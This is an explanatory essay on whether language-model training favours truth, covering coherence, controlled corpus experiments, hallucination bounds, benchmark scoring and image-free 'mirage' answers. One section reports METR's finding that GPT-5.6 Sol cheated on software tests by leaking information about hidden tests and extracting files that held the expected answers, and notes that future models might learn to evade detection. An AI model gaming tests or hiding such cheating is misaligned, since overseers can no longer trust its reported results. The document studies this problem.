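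Queloz illustrates coherence with an example from Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone has a list of truths about the grid, which includes that there is exactly one x and that it is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. The list doesn't include that the x is not in the third column, but she can work this out, because the x must be in the middle row and she has already excluded that row's right-hand square.

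A language model could use coherence to fill gaps in its training texts and to correct errors in them. If one document dates a battle to a year after its commander died, everything else written about the commander counts against that date. Training a model to predict text rewards such corrections because a true pattern helps to predict many texts, while an isolated error helps to predict only one. Similarly, someone who learns to multiply can predict every correct product she reads, but she can't learn a rule that predicts the misprints.

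False statements can also fit together, as they do in astrology textbooks and in the testimony of witnesses who have agreed on a story. Queloz replies that a detective who believes such witnesses will eventually find indisputable evidence that contradicts them. He suggests that especially reliable sources could serve the same purpose for a language model. But this reply works only if there is evidence the liars did not control and the model connects it with what they said.

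Queloz also discusses a danger that the medieval philosopher Walter Burley pointed out. If Canberra is the capital of Australia, it follows that either Canberra is the capital of Australia or Paris is not the capital of France. Someone who later decides that Canberra is not the capital, but keeps the "either–or" sentence, must conclude that Paris is not the capital of France. Queloz takes this to show how far a single falsehood can spread. A careful reasoner would give up the "either–or" sentence too, since she believed it only because she thought Canberra was the capital. The danger is therefore greatest for a system that keeps no record of which beliefs support which others.

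He thinks current models probably make only limited use of coherence. Checking whether a word fits the preceding text is a good way to predict it, so pretraining encourages some consistency, mostly within a sentence or paragraph. Human raters encourage more of it when they mark down self-contradictory answers. But a model can give a consistent answer without having used consistency to reach it, and a consistent answer can still be false, just as a novelist can describe an invented city without contradiction.

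Queloz mainly claims that the argument is weaker for ethics and politics. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are many distinct values, which can conflict and which no common unit measures. I am mistaken if I believe that Paris is both west and east of Prague, but I may not be mistaken if I believe both that I ought to tell a friend the truth about his novel and that I ought to spare his feelings. Whichever I do, I may reasonably regret not doing the other. A model that treated every such conflict as an error in its training texts would get the subject wrong, and it could not fill gaps by inference as it could in geography.

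Utilitarians would reject this because they think a single value underlies all the others, and Kantians would say that real obligations never conflict. Even if the pluralists are right, it is consistent to say that honesty counts in favour of telling the friend and kindness counts against it. But such statements seem to lack coherence, because no number of them settles which consideration matters more in a new case. Some moral truths still follow from others. For example, if all torture is wrong, then torturing this prisoner is wrong.

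### A controlled test with contradictory mathematics

If the systematicity argument is right, training should favour the truth over scattered errors, but may not favour it over errors that follow a rule. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He trained them from scratch on 5,000 computer-generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so a model could not find the right answer by going with the majority.

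In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might contain a slip in the last step and end with 2x + 11. In another version, the wrong solutions for each type of problem all followed a single false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. That rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives a final answer of 2x + 5. A model can learn to predict wrong answers that follow such a rule as easily as the right ones.

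Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained models gave to the correct solution. For each problem he listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced, which for random errors was 12 on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data has a share of 50%, because half the solutions it saw were correct. A share reliably above 50% means the model favours the correct solution.

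The usual measure in this field compares the correct solution with just one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one is more probable. This pairwise measure exaggerates a model's preference for the truth. Suppose every problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model with no preference for the truth gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one. The correct answer wins every comparison, so the pairwise score is 100%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability is only 50%. Even with only two possible wrong answers, the correct one would win every comparison by 0.5 to 0.25.

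The table gives Krestnikov's results for the main corpus, averaged over four training runs. The pairwise column uses the average probability per token.

| Parameters in the model | Random errors, share | Random errors, pairwise score | Single false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

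All four sizes strongly favour the truth when measured by pairwise scores, but only the largest favours it when measured by the share, and by nine percentage points. The smaller models' very low shares don't mean that they favour errors, because small models tend to spread probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any errors, where the share should be 100%, it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. This leakage could hide a slight preference for the truth in the smaller models. In a different corpus, where each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and already above 50% at 12 million.

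When a single false rule supplied half the solutions, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. They favoured the correct solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. The pairwise measure is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. The models favoured the truth more when the errors were random. With four wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct one still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

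Krestnikov also trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on false answers that differed in how predictable they were. When the false answers were random, the correct answer's share was 54% to 57%. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the false answer, a rule the models could learn, the share fell to 43% to 45%. The models may simply have been less sure of the arithmetic in the second case, since the two corpora did not contain the same problems. They still gave the correct answer more probability than the false answer the digit determined.

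Consistency is not always enough to keep a false rule from losing to the truth. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct, but the correct solution still had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

The latest version of the paper withdraws several claims from the first. Krestnikov had argued that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, since one compact rule yields all the correct answers while scattered errors have to be stored one by one. His main evidence was that the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79% when he used two false rules instead of one, and to 90% with ten. But the share hardly changed between one rule and two, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten it was 38.7%. The pairwise score had risen because the probability of a wrong answer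 was split among more alternatives. He therefore no longer claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. He has also dropped the claims that models favour a consistent false rule over the truth and that they prefer truth at every size. Compression is still in the title, but he now describes it as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism he has measured.

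Krestnikov is the only author of this work, which used artificial corpora and models far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about commercial models. The false rules also had little in the corpus to contradict them. Someone who believed that a(b + c) equals ab + c would calculate 3 × (2 + 5) as 11, and anyone who can add and multiply would notice the mistake. Krestnikov tried a variant with chained verification, which raised the pairwise score against a consistent false rule, but he did not measure the share. The experiments show that consistent errors can survive when nothing else exposes them, but not whether they survive among millions of documents on related subjects.

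### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Popular misconceptions resemble Krestnikov's false rule more than his random errors, because many people repeat them in much the same form. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions to test whether models repeat these misconceptions too. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the answer is likely to appear in the model's training text, so that the training objective rewards it. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

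The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. Evasive answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if models that predicted human text better also reproduced more human misconceptions. The 58% score understates GPT-3's general truthfulness, however, because the researchers had discarded many questions that it consistently answered correctly.

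Later models do much better. In *KatotohananQA*, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) used a version of the test in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.85%, GPT-5 97.72% and Claude Sonnet 4 97.34%. We can't compare these scores directly with GPT-3's 58%, because guessing at random would score 50% on this version. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) report that larger models now seem to do better even before post-training. They also found that base models did substantially worse than post-trained models of similar general ability, and they attribute much of the difference to post-training.

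It is less clear what the later models have learned. Lin, Chua and Evans note that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, as a target during post-training. A model could then learn to reject famous misconceptions without getting better at telling true from false elsewhere. The answers also contain cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, using only six features such as length, hedging and negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout calculated that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on an older multiple-choice version with the question hidden. These cues alone cannot explain scores near 98%, but some of the correct answers may still depend on them.

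Nery and colleagues also translated the test into Filipino. GPT-5 scored the same in both languages, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.68% to 68.48% and DeepSeek-V3 from 84.68% to 57.22%. Some of the errors could come from misunderstanding the Filipino, but either way these two models' answers changed with the language of the question, which has no bearing on facts such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

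### Why error-free text still produces errors

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, which are called hallucinations. Misconceptions in the training texts cannot be the only cause, because Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce errors even if every document it learns from is true. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

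Coherence can't determine someone's birthday, because even complete knowledge of her career would not reveal the day she was born. A model trained on thousands of biographies will have learned that a date usually follows the words "was born on", so it assigns probabilities to dates even if it has no information about this person.

The proof relates producing statements to a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can act as a sorter. We accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. Kalai and colleagues show that

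rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and their actual frequency in the training distribution. The argument goes as follows:

1. Half the statements are valid and half are errors, so twice the rate of sorting mistakes equals the share of valid statements that we reject plus the share of errors that we accept.
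2. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If we accept a tenth of all possible errors, the model must be giving them more than a tenth of its total probability, so it will generate them more than a tenth of the time.
3. If we reject valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model gives about 30% of its own probability to rejected statements. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must belong to errors.
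4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the bound.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, but texts about such people always give a date. A model with no information gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so we reject every date, including the right one. We therefore misclassify only the valid statements, which are half of the total, so the misclassification rate is one half. The bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

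For arbitrary facts like these, the share that appears exactly once in the training data is an estimate of the share that doesn't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong. Models make few errors on facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

A model can also make mistakes about things that its training texts make clear. A trigram model, an early kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so if the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

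Hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict text poorly, so pretraining would not produce it. If a base model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements the sorter accepts, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss. Training therefore tends to make δ small, but this does not remove the errors.

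### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit.

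Some tests go further and encourage guessing. In the instructions for its version of *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of short factual questions, the research organisation Epoch AI tells models that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. That's reasonable if the aim is to find out how many facts a model can produce, but the score doesn't show whether the model can tell what it knows from what it is guessing.

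*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and was right on 55.9% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and was right on 54.1% of them. Gemini ranked first and Opus seventh, although they were about equally accurate when they answered. Gemini answered about 44% of all the questions wrongly, and Opus about 16%. If the test had deducted three points for each wrong answer, Opus would have ranked above Gemini, assuming neither changed its answers.

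Kalai and colleagues propose that every question should include a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should say "I don't know". At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. In general, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

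The usual scoring certainly favours guessing, but how much this contributes to hallucination is less clear. Developers don't train models only to do well on published tests, and they can penalise wrong answers during post-training whatever the tests reward. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. This fits their explanation, but any other feature of post-training that made the model overconfident would produce the same pattern.

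### Answers that a program can check

Post-training on tasks that a program can check seems to bring the reward closer to the truth, because a wrong answer earns nothing however convincing it sounds. But the reward depends on what the checker accepts. Suppose a model is asked to write a program that identifies primes, and the checker tries it on 53, 54 and 97. A program that looks only at the last digit could pass all three and earn the same reward as one that tries divisors. Adding 51 to the tests would expose it, because 51 ends in 1, as many primes do, but is divisible by 3. A vision-language model can likewise earn most of its reward without using the image if the questions' wording gives away most of the answers.

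Checking is closest to the truth in formal proof. A proof checker verifies every step according to fixed rules, so an argument that merely looks like a proof will fail. *FormalProofBench* (2026) tested 13 models on graduate-level mathematics in this way. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the theorems, and the others proved between 3% and 18.5%. Newer models may well do better, but even a low score is informative because plausible but invalid proofs can't raise it. The checker can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original question. If the translation contains a mistake, a valid proof can establish the wrong thing.

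Reward and truth can diverge more easily in software tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found examples when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

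The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The higher ones are especially doubtful because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out. Judging by other test results from OpenAI and the general trend, METR thought Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

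A model that copies the expected answer from a hidden file will be right whenever the file is right, and will repeat any mistake the file contains. A checker that compares the answer with the same file cannot detect the copying, so in training it would give a copied answer the same reward as one the model had worked out.

METR's results come from an evaluation, so they do not establish that training on checkable tasks taught Sol to cheat. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat. But if nobody notices a loophole during training, successful cheating earns a reward, and training will make cheating more likely.

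Developers can look for cheating and penalise it, but a model could avoid the penalty either by solving the tasks honestly or by cheating without being detected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. It said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

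## Experiments that change the facts or the cues

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on a fact or on a cue by changing one and keeping the other the same. A truth-sensitive answer changes to the new correct one when the fact changes and stays the same when only the cue changes. The image program that sorts animals by background fails both tests, since it calls a camel on grass a cow and a cow on a beach a camel.

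Passing only one of these tests proves little. A program that answers "cow" to every picture gives the same answer when the background changes, but also when the animal changes. The experimenter also has to be sure that changing a cue does not change the fact. A cow moved to a beach is still a cow, but changing a patient's age in a medical question may change the right diagnosis.

Experimenters can also remove the evidence, and the model should then decline to answer. A model that answers anyway may still be sensitive to truth when it has the evidence, but it is not responsive to truth as such.

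### Descriptions of images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds and handwritten notes, and gave them to vision-language models without the images. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply mentioned that the image was missing or showed uncertainty, and counted all other replies as mirages.

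The models, which included late 2025 leaders such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the appropriate anatomical details. Gemini 3 Pro gave an exact count of 98 people in a crowd.

The mirage rate depended on the prompt's wording. When Asadi and colleagues added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat applications detected the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but this advantage disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment.

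Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that were not provided, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but taken together, diseases were much more common, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so we can't infer from these figures how often a model would invent a diagnosis without that statement. The same thing could happen in a hospital if software reported an attachment that had failed to upload.

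### What the text gives away

A model can correctly answer a question about an image or video it hasn't been shown. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This share ranged from about 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests required the model to select an option, so these runs measure how well the models can answer from the text alone, not whether they would decline to answer.

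The share of accuracy a model keeps without the images is misleading because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on five-option questions with the images and guesses at random without them, it will score about 20% and appear to have kept a third of its ability. The table subtracts these 20 points from both scores. It uses the counts that Asadi and colleagues give for MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise.

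| Test and model | Right with images | Right without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
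| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Even after this correction, models can answer many of the questions from the text alone. But Gemini 3 Pro's results do not fit the study's claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 percentage points with them.

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when the image was missing without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, it did better without the notice in 23 categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The notice is a good reason to decline to answer, but it does not make any option less likely to be right, and the question contained the same clues either way. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image draws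 on hidden patterns in the test that it does not use when guessing. The notice might also have just made the model more cautious. Asadi and colleagues compared the two conditions on only one model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. People who design tests often use such guessing prompts to weed out questions that don't need the image, and they may be missing many of them.

Some of the hidden patterns probably come from the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two tests when the prompt included the test's name, which contains no information about any particular image. Models may have learned how a test tends to phrase its right answers, or some of its questions may have been in their training data.

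To see how well a model could do using only such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. These came from the public training set of ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 questions. The model never received an X-ray. On questions held back for testing, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

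The radiologists in the comparison are probably the three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, described in *ReXVQA* (2025). They answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases, and the best of them got 77.27% right. Unlike the small model, they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, and they were trying to read the X-rays. The model's result shows that a high score on this test doesn't require looking at an X-ray, but not that the model has learned more radiology than the residents have.

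### Whether the fault lies with the benchmarks or the models

When a model scores well without seeing the images, the fault is mainly in the benchmark. If a question describes a 70-year-old smoker with weight loss and a cough, a good doctor will also have a guess before she sees the X-ray. Using this information is not a mistake, and a model that uses it may still change its answer when it receives the image. But if the model describes an X-ray it was never given, that is the model's fault, even if the diagnosis is right.

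Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured how much seeing the image improved five models' accuracy on ten benchmarks. The table gives averages for five of the benchmarks. The accuracies exclude questions on which a model returned an empty reply.

| Benchmark | Gave an answer without the image | Right without the image | Right with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
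| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 39% | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 33% | 9% | 84% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 75% | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 86% | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 80% | 41% | 43% |

The models clearly used the images of documents. Nobody can answer "What is the total?" without seeing the invoice, and the models' accuracy rose from 12% to 89% when they could see the page. They also declined more often on these questions when the image was missing. On the microscope and medical questions, they rarely declined and gained very little from the image. The gain might be larger under other conditions, since Ahmed and colleagues cut off long answers, and the models in Asadi and colleagues' study gained far more on the same two tests.

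Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.8%, although neither had answered any of them correctly without the images. This is strong evidence that their answers depended on the images.

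On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the model can't read microscope images, because the filter removes questions where the text suggests the right answer and keeps those where it suggests a wrong one. A model that relies even partly on the text will therefore do badly on the remaining questions. The filter also removes many questions by chance, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions.

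None of this shows whether a model used the image on a particular question. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. This is only a rough guide, because a model might read the answer off the image in one case and guess it correctly in the other. They then reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, rewording alone changed the reply from a mirage to a statement that the model could not answer without the image, or the reverse. Whether the model reported that the image was missing therefore depended partly on the question's wording, a cue unrelated to whether the image was there.

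Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. Their evidence is that a classifier could separate mirage-like replies from others using the model's internal activity, and did so best on a radiology test whose questions contain few clues. They present this as a hypothesis because the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, better benchmarks would expose the first kind but would not prevent the second.

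### The cost of ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training loss. They prove that a model which ignores the image can do no better than a certain amount worse than one that uses it, and that this amount is the information the image adds once the question is known. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The proof uses entropy, which is the average surprise that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. If an answer a has probability p(a), the entropy is

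H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The proof then goes as follows:

1. For a given question and image, a model that assigns probabilities r(a) has an average loss of H plus a penalty for the difference between r and p. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if r equals p. The best possible model therefore gives the true probabilities.
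2. Averaged over all questions and images, the loss of the best model is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both are known.
3. A model that ignores the image has to give the same probabilities whatever the image shows. The best it can do is to match how often each answer is right for that question, which gives a loss of H(A|Q).
4. The difference between the two losses is H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V). This is the definition of I(A;V|Q), the information that the image carries about the answer once the question is known.

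Suppose the question is always "Is there a fracture?" and the image determines the answer. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. The table shows the lowest loss a model can achieve without using the image.

| Share of images for which the answer is "yes" | Extra loss from ignoring the image | Accuracy of always giving the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 90% |
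| 99% | 0.08 bits | 99% |

In the second case, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.15 bits on each of the 90% of images that show a fracture and 3.32 bits on each of the others, for an average of 0.47 bits. The model still ignores the image, and its average loss is about half what it was in the first case. But it is now right 90% of the time, so someone who saw only its accuracy might think it could read X-rays.

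A loss of 0.47 bits is still considerable, and training would tend to reduce it if the network could learn to recognise fractures. The proof shows that a low loss cannot rule out a model that ignores images when the questions give away most of the answers. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training will produce such a model. If the image adds no information, ignoring it does not increase the loss, and there is nothing wrong with the answer.

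The proof also doesn't explain why models describe images that are missing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so a model that declines to answer in such cases can have the same training loss as one that invents a fracture. They suggest that a model responds as if it had been given the image that most often accompanies such a question. People tend to photograph or scan things that are noteworthy, which could explain why invented medical images so often show disease.

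### Training models to decline

If the missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Ahmed and colleagues first took the part of the model that connects images to text and trained it to match each question with its own image. They then retrained the language part on 3,000 questions. Each question appeared once with the right image, once with a black image, once with a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and once with an unrelated image. The model had to answer when the image was right and decline otherwise.

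They applied this method in 15 training runs on ten models and tested the results on 1,000 new questions. The share of mirages on black and wrong images fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% in the original models to between 2.9% and 18.1%. On a benchmark built in a different way, mirages also fell, from 38.0% to 5.2% in the model they tried.

Retraining also made the models sometimes decline to answer when they had the right image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, these false refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, false refusals reached 44.3%, and accuracy with the right image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. That run also had the fewest mirages of all, but a model could avoid mirages entirely by always declining.

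Much of the variation seems to be in how readily the models decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues made one Qwen model less inclined to begin a refusal, without retraining it. Its false refusals fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, but its mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the use, since a hospital might accept many unnecessary refusals to avoid one invented tumour, while someone sorting holiday photographs would not.

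They also retrained the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples, without the earlier matching stage. The results show what the model learned from each selection.

| Images used in retraining | Mirages on black images | Mirages on wrong images, same domain | Mirages on unrelated images | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
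| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on right images made the mirages far more common, which supports the idea that ordinary training encourages them. The model trained on right and black images never failed on a black image, but it answered over 90% of the questions paired with a wrong image. It had learned to decline in response to a cue, blackness, rather than to missing evidence. Training on all four kinds of image made it much better on wrong images too, but it still failed most often on wrong images from the right domain, where it had to check whether the image showed what the question asked about.

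The true rates are probably lower than these, because the language model that judged the replies found more mirages than people did. In a sample of 420 replies, weighted to represent all the replies in that check, the model found mirages in 39.0% and people found them in 24.6%. People also found a far lower rate of mirages in the retrained model's replies than in the original's. They disagreed with each other on about a third of the wrong images from the same domain, so these cases are hard even for people to judge.

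Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its input. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. They used a separate network to measure how well the image matched the question and withheld the answer if the match was poor, which reduced the rate to 7.5%. This gives the whole system some corrective control in Reynolds's sense, although the model itself is no more responsive to truth than before.

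### Altered problems in text

Experiments with text can also change the facts and the cues separately. In a problem about how many apples Anna has left after giving 5 of her 12 to a friend, the answer should stay the same when Anna becomes Omar, but change from 7 to 9 when 12 becomes 14. A harder test keeps the wording of a familiar problem mostly intact but changes a fact that determines the answer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and she should then switch to the remaining door. But if the doors are glass and she has picked the one with the car, she should keep her choice.

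*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) used the first method, generating new versions of school arithmetic problems. Models' accuracy was fairly stable when only the names changed, but fell when the numbers did. Some models went wrong when a problem contained an irrelevant remark. In a problem about counting kiwis, the remark that five of them were smaller than average led OpenAI's o1-mini to subtract five.

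In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues made small changes to difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of the errors came from applying the old method to the new problem, as a person would who had learned to choose methods by how problems look. But the new problems could also be harder, so reliance on appearance may not explain the whole drop. Current models are also well ahead of o1-mini and may do better.

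### Defining a concept and applying it

An experimenter can also keep the concept and change the task. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

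When asked whether something was an example of the concept, the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. They also failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when editing one. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill a gap in such a poem, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when asked about the result.

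Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. They argue that a few well-chosen questions can establish that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. But if a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, the same questions establish much less. Similarly, the repaired rule for primes gives the right answer to every two-digit question and fails only on numbers that the test leaves out.

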